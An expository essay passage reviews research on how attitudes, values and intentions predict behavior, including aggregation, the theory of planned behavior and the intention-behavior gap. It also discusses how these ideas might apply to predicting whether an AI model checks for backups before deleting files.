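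Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, went further by giving people real opportunities to act. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, then over the next eight months offered each resident various chances to help the environment and recorded who took them. The attitude score correlated .29 on average with the single acts and .62 with an index that combined them. Because the sample was small, the true correlation with the index could plausibly be anywhere from about .40 to .77, but even .40 is higher than the average for single acts.

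Combining as few as three behaviors can strengthen their correlation with attitudes. In 1982 John Sivacek and William Crano studied students' responses to a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. They recorded whether each student signed a petition against it, whether the student volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours the student pledged. Attitudes toward the exam correlated between .34 and .43 with the individual measures and .60 with a scale that combined all three.

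### Why adding up acts works

Whether someone donates to a church this month depends on their attitude, but also on whether rent is due and whether anyone asked. Whether they help at the picnic depends on their attitude and the weather. The attitude pushes in the same direction every time, while the other influences differ from act to act and tend to cancel out when the acts are added up.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect when a researcher adds up *k* acts. It assumes that the attitude and each act are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, that every act correlates *r* with the attitude, and that any two acts correlate *c* with each other.

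Start with the covariance of the attitude and the total, which is the average product of the two. Each act contributes *r*, so the covariance is *kr*. Now take the variance of the total. Each of the *k* acts contributes its own variance of 1. Each act also overlaps with the *k* - 1 others, and every such overlap contributes *c*, which adds *k*(*k* - 1)*c*. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the attitude's standard deviation is 1. So the attitude correlates with the total at

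*kr* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* - 1)*c*)

and dividing the top and bottom by √*k* gives

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* - 1)*c*)

If an attitude correlates only .20 with each act, and the acts correlate .08 with one another, the numerator for ten acts is .20 × 3.16, or .63, and the denominator is the square root of 1.72, or 1.31. The attitude therefore correlates .48 with the ten acts combined. For a hundred acts the correlation is .67, in the middle of the range that Fishbein and Ajzen found. The table compares this case with two others.

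| Number of acts | Different acts (*r* = .20, *c* = .08) | Near-repeats of one act (*r* = .20, *c* = .80) | Acts unrelated to the attitude (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 | 0 |
| 3 | .32 | .21 | 0 |
| 10 | .48 | .22 | 0 |
| 30 | .60 | .22 | 0 |
| 100 | .67 | .22 | 0 |

The last column shows that adding more acts doesn't raise the correlation if the attitude is unrelated to them, because the numerator stays at zero. The numerator is also zero if half the acts correlate .20 with the attitude and half correlate -.20, because their contributions cancel. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which way each act counts. Working on Sundays, for example, might count against religiosity.

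The middle column matters for anyone who tests software, because software tests are easy to repeat. Running one task a hundred times measures behavior on that task very precisely, but the task's peculiarities affect every run, so they don't average out. An engineer who wanted to know whether a security score predicts cautious behavior would learn more from ten different situations than from a hundred runs of the task with the folder that may hold the only copy of something.

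Ajzen and colleagues make a similar point about discrimination against people with mental illness. A researcher could record one act, such as refusing to rent someone an apartment, with perfect reliability and still not have measured discrimination, which takes many forms. The recorded acts have to cover the subject as broadly as the attitude does.

Aggregation doesn't help predict any single act. When the total of 100 religious acts correlates .67 with the attitude, each act still correlates .20 with it. The questionnaire predicts fairly well how religious a person's life is overall, but it is a poor predictor of whether they will be in church next Sunday.

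### When a general attitude predicts a single act anyway

General attitudes sometimes predict single acts reasonably well. After Wicker's review, many psychologists looked for the people and situations in which this happens, and two factors have held up: a personal stake in the issue and direct experience with it.

Sivacek and Crano's exam study shows the effect of a personal stake, because some students would have had to take the exam and others would not. Attitudes correlated between .24 and .42 with the three acts among the third of students with the least at stake, and between .60 and .74 among the third with the most. In the group with the most at stake, the correlation with the combined scale was .82.

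Dennis Regan and Russell Fazio used five types of puzzle to test whether direct experience matters. Some participants worked on examples of each type, while others read a description and looked at examples that someone had already solved. Everyone then rated how interesting the puzzles were and had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. The correlation between people's ratings and what they chose to do was a little over .50 for those who had tried the puzzles and about .20 for those who had not.

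Fazio later explained such results with the MODE model, short for "motivation and opportunity as determinants". People who have the time and motivation to think can recall or work out their attitude toward something and use it to decide what to do. When they are rushed or indifferent, an attitude can affect what they do only if it comes to mind automatically, which requires a strong link in memory between the thing and a feeling about it. Researchers gauge the strength of the link by how quickly someone answers a question about the attitude. A personal stake and direct experience both make people answer faster, which fits the model.

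This research is useful, but it makes prediction harder in one respect, because finding that attitudes predict behavior for some people also means finding that they don't for others. Whether a trait affects the link between attitudes and behavior can also depend on the situation. For instance, the link should be weaker in people who adapt their behavior to their company, but in one study it was weaker only when the researchers first asked participants to think about their attitudes.

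How well attitudes predict behavior also depends on the act. David Wallace and three coauthors pooled 466 results in 2005 and found weaker correlations for acts that are difficult and for acts that other people press us to perform. Ajzen and colleagues suspect that many of the difficult acts depend on resources, such as money, or on help from others. A person's evaluation of an act doesn't measure whether they have these, even when it closely matches the behavior.

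### Values are more general still

A value questionnaire is about as general as a questionnaire can be. The PVQ item about a man who wants to live in secure surroundings specifies no action, context or time, and its target is little more than a topic. Under the principle of compatibility, a security score should therefore relate weakly to any one cautious act and much more strongly to a broad record of cautious behavior.

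Roccas and Sagiv (2017), in the edited volume *Values and Behavior*, describe this breadth as an advantage. They argue that a specific attitude mainly predicts the act it concerns, whereas a value can predict both small and large acts. Benevolence scores have predicted how much money people contribute in a laboratory game, whether they volunteer to help an experimenter, whether they lend things to neighbors, and which career they choose. But "predicted" here means only that a relation was detectable, and it can still be very small, as Schwartz's figures on alcohol showed.

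An earlier work with the same main title, *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003), gives a better idea of how strongly values and behavior are related. It examined common, recurring behaviors that express each of the ten values. Consistent with the theory, each set of behaviors correlated most strongly with the value it was supposed to express, and also positively with that value's neighbors on the circle. The strength of the correlations varied a great deal from value to value.

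| Relation to the behaviors that express it | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Security, the value in the engineer's instruction, is in the bottom row. So even among people, and with behaviors chosen to express security, a security score only weakly predicts how security-minded someone's behavior is.

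Social norms are a likely reason. In a chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book, the psychologist Ronald Fischer observes that values relate less closely to behaviors that face strong social expectations, such as helping others. Nearly everyone locks the front door, including people who care little about security, so a locked door doesn't show how much someone cares about it. Nobody is expected to skydive, so people who do it presumably want the excitement. Almost all the hotels in LaPiere's study behaved alike, which is an extreme case of the same problem.

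Fischer tried to estimate the average strength of the relation between values and behavior by pooling studies, but the studies were too few and too scattered to combine. There were enough studies to do this for values and attitudes. Fischer complains that psychologists had largely stopped studying behavior and now asked people what they thought, felt or remembered doing. Researchers had systematically examined only one kind of actual behavior, which was play in economic games.

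Lee, Bardi and colleagues later revisited the question in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*. They accept that the relations are usually weak to moderate, but argue that an ordinary correlation hides differences by combining people who rate a value highly with people who don't. They estimated the correlation separately at different levels of importance, in a large and varied sample, and concluded that values relate more closely to behavior among people who rate them highly. On this view, people who find tradition supremely important behave differently from those who find it important, but there is no such difference between people who care little about it and those who hardly care at all.

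These correlations don't show that the values produced the behavior. Fischer describes an experiment with 40 people in which some did a breathing exercise together and the rest solved puzzles. The breathing group then gave more weight to conservation values such as tradition, and less to self-direction. If half an afternoon's activity can shift value scores, some of the correlation between religious values and religious observance may come from years of observance. The direction of influence doesn't matter for predicting churchgoing, but it matters a good deal to someone who hopes to change behavior by changing values.

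### Is a matched question just a restatement of the behavior?

A skeptic could say that researchers have discovered very little if they have to ask about taking the Pill to predict who takes it, because the question and the behavior are so nearly the same that they naturally agree.

Attitude questions probably do more than restate the behavior they predict. They ask how good or bad an act would be, and many people think it would be excellent to exercise three times a week but never do. Kraus's correlation of .54 leaves 71 percent of the variance in behavior unexplained, while a mere restatement of the behavior should leave almost none. A stated intention comes closer to restating the act, but research on the theory of planned behavior shows that people often fail to act even on their intentions.

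The skeptic does have a point about explanation, because a matched attitude may predict behavior partly by reflecting a choice the person has already made. By late pregnancy, many of the women in the infant feeding study must have decided how they would feed the baby, and that decision could as easily have shaped their attitude as resulted from it. Likewise, a woman who already takes the Pill has probably come to think well of taking it. Such an attitude is still a good predictor, as an opinion poll is the day before an election, but we learn little from it about where the choice came from.

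Matched questions also have a practical drawback. Each is informative about one act, so a researcher has to think of every act of interest beforehand and write a question for it. Much of the appeal of a general questionnaire was that it avoided this work. The drawback could be serious for a language model that will meet situations its makers have not imagined, though experiments would have to show whether matched questions work better for models at all.

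In Fishbein and Ajzen's 1974 study, a person's overall view of religion predicted their total across 100 religious behaviors. This result is not trivial, because the overall view does not restate any of those behaviors.

### Was it behavior, or a report of behavior?

That study is open to a different objection, because the participants reported the 100 behaviors themselves. The mothers, exercisers and drug users in the matched studies also reported their own behavior. Kraus found that correlations tended to be higher when researchers relied on self-reports, and some of the difference is probably artificial. People like to appear consistent, and they may also have a habitual way of answering, such as presenting themselves as devout, that affects every questionnaire they fill in.

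Aggregation makes this worse, because adding up acts strengthens whatever they have in common with the questionnaire, whether that is piety or a wish to seem pious, and the resulting correlation doesn't show which it is. Suppose religious attitudes have no connection with religious acts, but a habit of sounding devout correlates .40 with the attitude score and .40 with each of 100 reported acts. Every act will then correlate .16 (.40 × .40) with the attitude score and with every other act. By the formula, the total will correlate .39 with the attitude score, which would look like a solid finding.

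Weigel and Newman's study of 44 residents is stronger evidence than its size suggests because the researchers observed behavior instead of relying on self-reports. They recorded who took up each opportunity to act, and a habit of sounding green on paper would not by itself get anyone to do so. Their correlation of .62 is close to the .61 to .71 from the 1974 self-reports. Sivacek and Crano's .60 also came from recorded acts, although these were students' pledges to help, not hours worked. On this evidence, the principle of aggregation seems to hold, even if bias inflated the 1974 correlations somewhat.

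Research on values has less of this kind of support. Some studies asked an acquaintance to report on the person's behavior, and Fischer notes that values correlate consistently more weakly with these reports than with people's own. Bias in the self-reports surely explains part of the gap. But acquaintances can't easily know whether someone studies late at night before exams, which the questionnaire asks about, and they may describe someone they like generously. Friends also tend to share values, which can distort what they notice. The correlations with self-reports are probably too high, and those with acquaintances' reports are probably too low, at least for private behavior.

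## What does the theory of planned behavior add?

A patient recovering from surgery may like the idea of exercise but be put off by a sister who says it is risky or by a bad knee. A question about the patient's attitude would miss both reasons, even if it matched the behavior perfectly. Fishbein and Ajzen's theory of reasoned action, from 1975, considered other people's approval as well as the attitude. In 1985 Ajzen added obstacles and called the result the theory of planned behavior. Both theories deal with one act at a time, so every question in a study should ask about the same target, action, context and time.

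### From beliefs to an act

Suppose the patient is deciding whether to exercise three times a week for the next three months. Under the theory, the decision starts from three kinds of belief:

- *Behavioral beliefs* are about what the exercise would lead to, such as more strength or sore legs. Together they produce an attitude toward exercising.
- *Normative beliefs* are about whether particular people, such as a doctor or a sister, would approve. Together they produce a *subjective norm*, which is the patient's sense of social pressure.
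- *Control beliefs* are about what would help or get in the way, such as a nearby gym or knee pain. Together they produce *perceived behavioral control*, the patient's sense of being able to exercise.

The attitude, norm and perceived control shape the patient's intention to exercise. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, describes intention as an indication of "how hard people are willing to try". The intention leads to exercise if the patient is actually able to do it.

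"Reasoned" is a slightly misleading word here. Ajzen and colleagues claim only that intentions follow consistently from whatever people believe. They allow the beliefs to be biased, mistaken or even irrational, and they don't suppose people go through the whole chain before every act.

Schulze and Wittmann give the formulas. The attitude *A* is proportional to a sum over the beliefs that come readily to mind, perhaps five to nine of them:

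*A* ∝ *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*e*ₙ

Here *b* is how likely the person thinks an outcome is, and *e* is how good or bad that outcome would be. The subjective norm *N* has the same form. For each important person, the researcher multiplies the likelihood that this person wants the act done by the respondent's motivation to comply. For perceived control *C*, the researcher multiplies the likelihood that some factor will be present by its power to help or hinder. The intention *I* is then a weighted sum:

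*I* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*N* + *w*₃*C*

The theory of reasoned action had only the first two terms. Researchers estimate the weights from data and expect them to differ between acts and between groups of people.

The table works through the beliefs of one invented patient.

| Belief | Likelihood | Multiplied by | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise will bring back my strength | .9 | +3 (very good) | +2.7 |
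| It will make me sore | .8 | -1 (slightly bad) | -0.8 |
| It will cut into my reading time | .4 | -1 (slightly bad) | -0.4 |
| *Attitude total* | | | *+1.5* |
| My doctor wants me to | .9 | 2 (some wish to comply) | +1.8 |
| My sister wants me to | .4 | 3 (strong wish to comply) | +1.2 |
| *Norm total* | | | *+3.0* |
| There will be a gym nearby | .9 | +1 (helps a little) | +0.9 |
| My knee will hurt | .7 | -3 (hinders a lot) | -2.1 |
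| *Control total* | | | *-1.2* |

The three totals are on different scales, so we convert each to the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average for all patients. Say this patient's attitude is 1 above average, the norm is average, and the control is 1 below. With weights of .4, .2 and .3, the intention is .4 × 1 + .2 × 0 + .3 × (-1) = .1, which is barely above average despite the favorable attitude.

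The example also suggests what might change the patient's mind. A leaflet about the benefits would do little because the patient already believes most of it. It could at most raise the first likelihood from .9 to 1, which would raise the intention from .1 to .22 if one standard deviation of attitude is 1.0. A knee treatment that cut the expected chance of pain from .7 to .1 would raise the control total by 1.8, which would raise the intention to .55 if one standard deviation of control is 1.2.

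The multiplication is probably the weakest part of the theory. If a researcher scores the outcomes from 1 to 7 instead of from -3 to +3, our patient's attitude total rises from 1.5 to 9.9. A second patient has the same beliefs but expects no soreness. This patient is more favorable than the first on the original scale, with a total of 2.3, but less favorable on the new one, with 7.5, because even a bad outcome now adds to the total. Schulze and Wittmann found that the multiplied scores did not contribute significantly to predicting attitudes and norms. Sorting the beliefs into several dimensions, instead of adding them into one total, explained about 10 percent more of the variance.

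### Perceived and actual control

In the theory, perceived control affects intention, since people seldom set out to do what they think they can't. Actual control then limits whether they can act on that intention. Someone who firmly intends to give blood can't do so if the clinic judges them ineligible.

Researchers can rarely measure actual control, because they would have to know everything that might help or hinder the behavior. Instead, they ask about perceived control and hope the answer is accurate. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, doubt that it often is. They quote Ajzen's remark that "all kinds of possibilities open up" when perceived control is inaccurate.

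If control limits action, intentions should predict behavior better among people who have more of it. For behavior *B*, that means a formula with a product in it:

*B* = *v*₁*I* + *v*₂*C* + *v*₃*IC*

A positive *v*₃ means that each extra unit of intention produces more behavior when control is high. Armitage and Conner found 19 studies that had tested this properly, and nine of them detected the effect. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Behavioral Control Moderating Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, pooled 39 datasets on health behaviors, with 13,121 participants, and confirmed it. Ajzen had also expected control to strengthen the effects of attitude and norm on intention, but the pooled data showed no such effect. All the datasets came from the laboratories of two members of the 2022 team. The team used every suitable dataset, published or not, so selective publication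 is less of a worry, but other populations might give different results.

### How well does the theory predict behavior?

Armitage and Conner pooled 185 studies published up to the end of 1997. The table gives their main averages.

| Predictor | Outcome | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Intention | .49 | 24% |
| Subjective norm | Intention | .34 | 12% |
| Perceived control | Intention | .43 | 18% |
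| All three together | Intention | .63 | 39% |
| Intention | Behavior | .47 | 22% |
| Intention and perceived control | Behavior | .52 | 27% |

Ajzen and colleagues list other meta-analyses in which the correlation between intention and behavior ranges from .45 to .62, and the lowest in Schulze and Wittmann's list is .41. With a correlation of .47, about 66 of every 100 people with above-average intentions are above average in the behavior. The .47 is slightly lower than the .54 Kraus found for matched attitudes, although intention is supposed to be closer to the act. But the .54 comes from few studies, and the average across all of Kraus's studies was .38.

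Perceived control adds little to the prediction of behavior. Armitage and Conner found that it added an average of two percentage points within each study. The last two rows of the table differ by five points, but they come from different sets of studies. The amount control adds depends heavily on the behavior. It was 1 percent for attending an exercise class, which most participants felt able to do, and 12 percent for smoking, which smokers in another study felt they could hardly control.

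The subjective norm was the weakest of the three predictors of intention, partly because many researchers measured it with a single question. Its correlation with intention was .28 in studies that used one question and .38 in studies that used several. The weight of the norm also depends on the situation. In a 1970 experiment, Ajzen and Fishbein had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players' intentions followed the subjective norm when the researchers encouraged cooperation and their own attitudes when the researchers encouraged competition.

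Armitage and Conner also found that intention and perceived control explained 31 percent of the variance in self-reported behavior but only about 20 percent in observed behavior. The gap was especially large in a 1988 study of tax evasion, where people's attitudes and norms correlated with what they said about their own evasion but not with official records. Such gaps could also arise from mismatched measures, not just from bias. Someone who says they intend to "eat a low-fat diet" and later says they did has answered two matching questions, but a laboratory test of calories from fat measures something more specific.

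The best-known figure for health behavior comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by McEachan and three coauthors. They pooled 237 prospective tests, in which researchers measured beliefs first and behavior later, and found that the theory explained 19.3 percent of the variance in behavior, equivalent to a correlation of about .44. The theory predicted behavior considerably less well over longer periods, among non-students, and when researchers measured behavior objectively.

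### Where values come in

Ajzen and colleagues treat values as background factors, like age, personality or mood, which affect a behavior by changing what people believe about it. In a study across Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa, people with altruistic values had more favorable attitudes toward the environment, and the values affected environmental behavior through those attitudes.

This helps to explain why value scores predict single acts so weakly. If each link in a chain works only through the next, the correlations multiply. Suppose that the value of security correlates .30 with the attitude toward some cautious act. With Armitage and Conner's averages for the other two links, security would correlate with the act at

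.30 × .49 × .47 = .07

A value can also work through the norm or through perceived control, so the real figure might be higher, though probably still small.

### The call to retire the theory

In 2014 the health psychologists Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares published an editorial called "Time to retire the theory of planned behaviour". They agreed that the theory leaves most behavior unexplained, but they objected mainly that parts of it are false.

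One of those parts is the assumption of sufficiency, that everything else affects behavior only through the theory's own components. The editorial cites evidence that age, income, health and surroundings predict how active people are even after researchers account for their intentions and perceived control. Past behavior poses a similar problem for the assumption. In a 1995 study of students, described by Ajzen and colleagues, the theory explained 41 percent of the variance in exercise six months later, and adding past exercise raised this to 54 percent.

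Ajzen and colleagues reply that past behavior can't explain anything, because we would still have to ask why the person behaved that way before. This is fair, but habit is a possible explanation that the theory leaves out. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, a largely favorable 2025 review, describes a meta-analysis in which habit and intention separately predicted health behavior. Habit mattered more for simple acts and for acts that people are likely to repeat until they become automatic. On this evidence the sufficiency assumption looks wrong, at least for routine behavior.

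The editorial's other main argument is that most of the evidence for the theory is correlational and so can't establish causes. Sniehotta had tested the theory's causal claims in 2009 by randomly assigning students to different messages about using the university's sports facilities. Some messages dealt with outcomes, some with other people's approval and some with obstacles. Attendance records showed who then went.

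| Topic of the message | Component it was meant to change | Did that component change? | Did intention change? | Did attendance change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Attitude | Yes | No | No |
| Approval | Subjective norm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obstacles | Perceived control | No | No | Yes |

None of the messages produced the full sequence of changes the theory predicts. The message about obstacles is the hardest to explain with the theory, because it got students to the gym without changing their intentions or their sense of control. The questions may have missed a real change, but the theory was supposed to work with questions like these.

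Other experiments have had better results. In 1990 Brubaker and Fowler played male students a recorded message, written with the theory in mind, that encouraged them to examine themselves for testicular cancer. The message changed their beliefs, then their attitudes, norms and perceived control, then their intentions, and more of them examined themselves than in the groups that heard only information or nothing. But an early review of such programs, *Application of the Theory of Planned Behaviour in behaviour change interventions* (2002), found that effects were generally small and that programs researchers had developed from the theory worked no better than the rest.

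### Can the theory be wrong?

The psychologist Jane Ogden argued in 2003 that when a correlation predicted by the theory didn't appear, researchers tended to blame their measures rather than the theory. Some of the theory's claims are also close to common sense. If a study found that people mostly do what they don't intend to do, we would suspect a coding error before we doubted that intentions matter.

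An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls it odd that the 2014 editorial describes the theory as unfalsifiable but also cites experiments against it. The two complaints are compatible if they concern different claims. It is hard to imagine the claim that intentions predict behavior being false, but the claim that nothing outside the theory matters once we know a person's intention and control is easy to test and has fared badly. The formulas make the theory easier to falsify than a verbal summary does, though the free weights partly offset this because almost any pattern of attitudes and norms will fit some set of weights.

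Ajzen replied in *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well, and not ready to retire* (2014). The usual defense, which The Psychologist also gives, is that the theory predicts and explains behavior but was never meant as a guide to changing beliefs, so many failed programs show only that someone used it poorly. This defense accounts for the failed programs better than for Sniehotta's experiment, in which two of the messages changed what they targeted but behavior didn't change. Mark Conner, who had worked on both of the large meta-analyses, took a middle position in *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour* (2014).

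Evidence since then has mostly favored the theory's defenders on causation. Hagger and Hamilton (2023), in *Longitudinal tests of the theory of planned behaviour*, pooled 87 studies that followed people over time. Earlier attitudes, norms and control predicted later intentions and behavior even after the analysis adjusted for how stable each of these was, and there was little sign of influence in the other direction. The 2025 review describes two meta-analyses of randomized experiments, which found that changing the theory's components does change behavior, though by less than it changes intentions. One of them included only experiments that had succeeded in changing the component they targeted, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. According to the review, few studies have tested whether programs work through the process the theory describes.

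Simpson-Rojas (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the Theory of Planned Behavior in Physical Activity*, searched the literature on exercise up to September 2024 and again found the pattern the theory predicts. The pattern was somewhat weaker but still present when the model included past behavior. Attitudes also had a small direct effect on behavior, whereas the basic theory says they affect it only through intention.

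One of the dissertation's results complicates the principle of compatibility. Attitudes and norms had larger effects on behavior, by way of intention, when the intention question closely matched the behavior, but closely matching the belief questions to the later measures made no difference to the effects the theory predicts. Simpson-Rojas counted two measures as closely matched if they met at least three of the four criteria for target, action, context and time, a crude test that may have hidden some of the benefit. Psychologists still use the theory. *Behavior plan and the intention–behavior gap in physical activity*, published by Yin, Sun and colleagues in September 2026, reports another meta-analysis of an extended version.

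### What could the components mean for a language model?

The engineer whose assistant might delete the only copy of a folder could write a question for each component of the theory. To measure attitude, the engineer could ask the model how good or bad it would be to check for a backup before deleting. A model can rate an act as easily as a person can, but the rating alone doesn't show that an underlying attitude will affect how the model handles the deletion.

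For an assistant, the subjective norm corresponds most naturally to what the user and the developer want. The patient has to guess what a sister thinks, but these wishes are usually written in the user's message and the system prompt, so the engineer can change the norm by adding or removing a sentence. Among people the norm is the weakest predictor of intention, but that is probably not true of an assistant trained to follow instructions. The assistant has no separate "motivation to comply" that the engineer could measure beforehand and multiply by a belief. The engineer can count how often the assistant sides with the user when the developer wants something else, but this count is itself a record of behavior.

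The analogy works best for control. An assistant's actual control consists of its tools, its permissions and its ability to use them. If it has no command for listing backups, it can't check for one, whatever it answered on the questionnaire. Psychologists can almost never observe a person's actual control, but an engineer can read the assistant's list of tools. The assistant's account of what it can do corresponds to perceived control, and the engineer can compare it with that list. Ability is harder to establish, since a model may have the right tool and misuse it. A testable implication of the theory's product term is that answers about checking for backups should predict checking only in versions that have a working way to check.

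The analogy between a patient's intention and an assistant's may be only verbal. The patient forms an intention, keeps it for weeks and puts effort into it. If the assistant says in one conversation that it will check for a backup, it has no stored intention to carry out in a new conversation without memory of the first. Its answer could still predict its behavior very well, because the same model and the same instructions produce both. The answer would then be closer to what Armitage and Conner call a self-prediction ("How likely is it that you will…?") than to an intention ("I intend to…"). The difference hardly mattered for people, whose intentions correlated .57 with behavior and self-predictions .54 when each was combined with perceived control. Asking a model for a self-prediction is safer, because the question doesn't assume that the model has a plan.

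The concept of habit doesn't apply well to assistants either. People's habits grow stronger with repetition, but deleting a thousand folders doesn't make an assistant with fixed parameters more careless. Its past behavior can still be a useful predictor. The students' earlier exercise improved the prediction of their later exercise by 13 percentage points, but the researchers had to wait six months for the second measurement. An engineer could run the assistant on 50 similar deletion tasks in an afternoon. The record wouldn't explain why the assistant does or doesn't check, but the engineer could test whether the questionnaire predicts later behavior better than the record does.

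## Why do people fail to do what they said they would do?

*Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?* (Conner and Norman, 2024) reports a study of 392 student members of a university sports center in England. In the fall of 2011, the students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would exercise there at least three times a week over the next few months. The center's swipe-card records showed how often they visited in the next two weeks. The question matched the behavior fairly well, and the visit counts didn't rely on the students' memories, yet intentions correlated only .44 with visits. The 127 students who gave the highest rating averaged 2.91 visits a week, close to the three they intended. But the standard deviation was 2.64 visits, so many of them must have fallen well short.

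Most of the gap between intentions and behavior comes from people who mean to act and don't. According to Ajzen and colleagues, Paschal Sheeran's review *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) found that people who don't intend to exercise, use condoms or go for a cancer screening rarely do so, but that between 26 and 57 percent of people who intend to do these things don't do them. People with stronger intentions are more likely to act, but many still don't. In a study of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, 28 percent of people who scored 5 out of 7 on intention got the recommended amount of exercise, as did 33 percent of those who scored 6 and 51 percent of those who scored 7.

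Some of this lopsidedness is unsurprising, because staying at home takes no effort and people who plan to do it usually will. We should expect more failures among people who intend not to do something when it is hard to resist, such as smoking another cigarette.

### Campbell's explanation

Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that people are often consistent even when their words and actions seem to conflict. On his account, both express the same underlying disposition, but one response is harder than the other, so someone with a moderate disposition will give the easy response and not the hard one. Similarly, we wouldn't call a student inconsistent for getting an addition problem right and an integral wrong.

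Campbell applied this to LaPiere's study, where refusing by letter was easier than refusing in person. The account implies three kinds of owner:

| Owner's prejudice | Refuses by letter (easy) | Refuses in person (hard) | Seems inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Moderate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong | Yes | Yes | No |

Nearly every establishment that replied had served the couple in person and then refused by letter, so nearly all the owners would have to be in the middle row. The table has no row for an owner who accepts Chinese guests by letter and refuses them in person, and Campbell would be wrong if such owners were common.

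The account also explains why Pager and Quillian's employers showed the opposite mismatch, doing less than they had said they would. Telling an interviewer that you would hire an ex-offender is easier than calling an ex-offender back, so moderately willing employers did only the first. Linn's study of white women and interracial photographs fits too. Almost all the women who had said they were unwilling to release their photographs later signed very few releases, while only about half of those who had said they were very willing followed through.

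We may be able to predict which way behavior will differ from people's answers by asking which of the two is harder. But if we decide which was harder only after seeing what people failed to do, this account can explain any result. To test it, researchers need a separate measure of difficulty.

### Measuring how hard an act is

Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig built such a measure in 2010 from 50 environmental behaviors, ordered by difficulty. Recycling glass and paper is fairly easy, as Kaiser and Wilson (2019) explain in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*. Cycling to work is harder, and doing without a car is harder still. The difficulty of each behavior is based on how many people in the whole sample do it, so it doesn't depend on any one person's failure to do it.

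The scale uses the Rasch model, a formula that psychologists also use to score ability tests. If a person's attitude has strength *θ* and a behavior has difficulty *δ*, the probability *P* that the person does it is

*P* = *e*^(*θ* - *δ*) / (1 + *e*^(*θ* - *δ*))

When the attitude equals the difficulty, the probability of the behavior is one half. It rises toward 1 as the attitude gets stronger and falls toward 0 as the behavior gets harder. Suppose an owner in LaPiere's study has a prejudice of 1, refusing by letter has a difficulty of -1, and refusing in person has a difficulty of 4. The same owner then refuses by letter with a probability of .88 and in person with a probability of .05. An owner with a prejudice of 6 would refuse in person with a probability of .88, because the five extra units of prejudice offset the five extra units of difficulty.

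The formula makes the strong assumption that the order of difficulty is about the same for everyone. Cycling to work may be easier than recycling for someone who lives near the office and far from the nearest bottle bank. Kaiser and Wilson accept that researchers have to check the assumption in each population.

Ajzen and colleagues call the results for environmental behavior encouraging but want to see them repeated in other areas. They also point out that it is unclear whether *θ* measures an attitude, a value, an intention or just a tendency to behave in a certain way.

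Campbell himself worried that the approach was circular. If researchers infer someone's attitude from 50 behaviors, that attitude is bound to "explain" the same 50 behaviors. Kaiser and Wilson reply that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of responses and predict a different set. To demonstrate this, they used 44 survey items about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale to predict how people voted in the 1984 US presidential election. Guessing "Reagan" every time would have been right for 58 percent of voters, while predictions from the attitude scores were right for 87 percent.

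This shows that the method need not be circular, but it hardly tests Campbell's idea about difficulty. Marking a ballot for Reagan is no harder than marking it for Mondale. The hard part is getting to the polling station, but the analysis included only people who said they had voted for one of the two, so it left out anyone who had planned to vote and then stayed home.

### A test with real money

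Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004), in *Explaining the discrepancy between intentions and actions*, tested Campbell's account more directly. They had 160 college students vote, both hypothetically and for real, on whether to contribute $8 each to a scholarship fund. According to a script published by the US Forest Service, nobody would pay if half or fewer voted yes. As usual in such studies, the hypothetical vote overstated how willing people were to pay.

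Students who voted yes only when the money was imaginary viewed contributing no less favorably than students who voted yes both times, whereas Campbell's account predicts that their attitudes would be moderate and less favorable. Sheeran found much the same result in a reanalysis of data on exercise.

The experiment suggested instead that a hypothetical question brings more favorable beliefs to mind than a real one does. A student asked hypothetically may think mainly of the people the scholarships would help, but when really asked for $8, may think of the lunch it would buy. On this view, the attitude differs between the two occasions, whereas Campbell assumed that it stays the same and only the difficulty changes.

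Before a hypothetical vote, the researchers also read students a script that described the problem with such votes and reminded them that no one would actually pay. The script eliminated the overstatement, brought the students' beliefs, attitudes and intentions into line with those in the real vote, and made their answers predict real payments more accurately. This is an easy fix for a problem that had bothered researchers for decades, though it may not work where more is at stake.

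The result does not rule out Campbell's account. Losing $8 is a mild hardship, and difficulty may matter much more when an owner has to refuse a couple in person. Ajzen and colleagues conclude in their review that the question is still unsettled, but that the account cannot explain every case.

### Intentions that change or slip

People can also change their minds between saying what they will do and doing it. In 1999 Sheeran, Sheina Orbell and David Trafimow asked undergraduates twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Afterwards the students reported how many days a week they had studied. Intention correlated .58 with studying among students whose intentions had stayed about the same, but only .08 among those whose intentions had shifted, so the second group's answers were almost useless for predicting how much they studied.

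The contrast is usually smaller. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites seven studies of physical activity in which the correlation was .60 for stable intentions and .27 for unstable ones. In both cases, researchers measured stability rather than assigning it, so people with stable intentions might also have had more settled lives, which would make it easier to do what they planned.

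Longer delays between stating an intention and acting on it give people more time to change their minds. One review that Ajzen and colleagues cite found that the correlation between intention and behavior fell from .65 when the delay was less than a day to .40 when it was a year or more. The decline was statistically significant only where researchers had measured behavior objectively.

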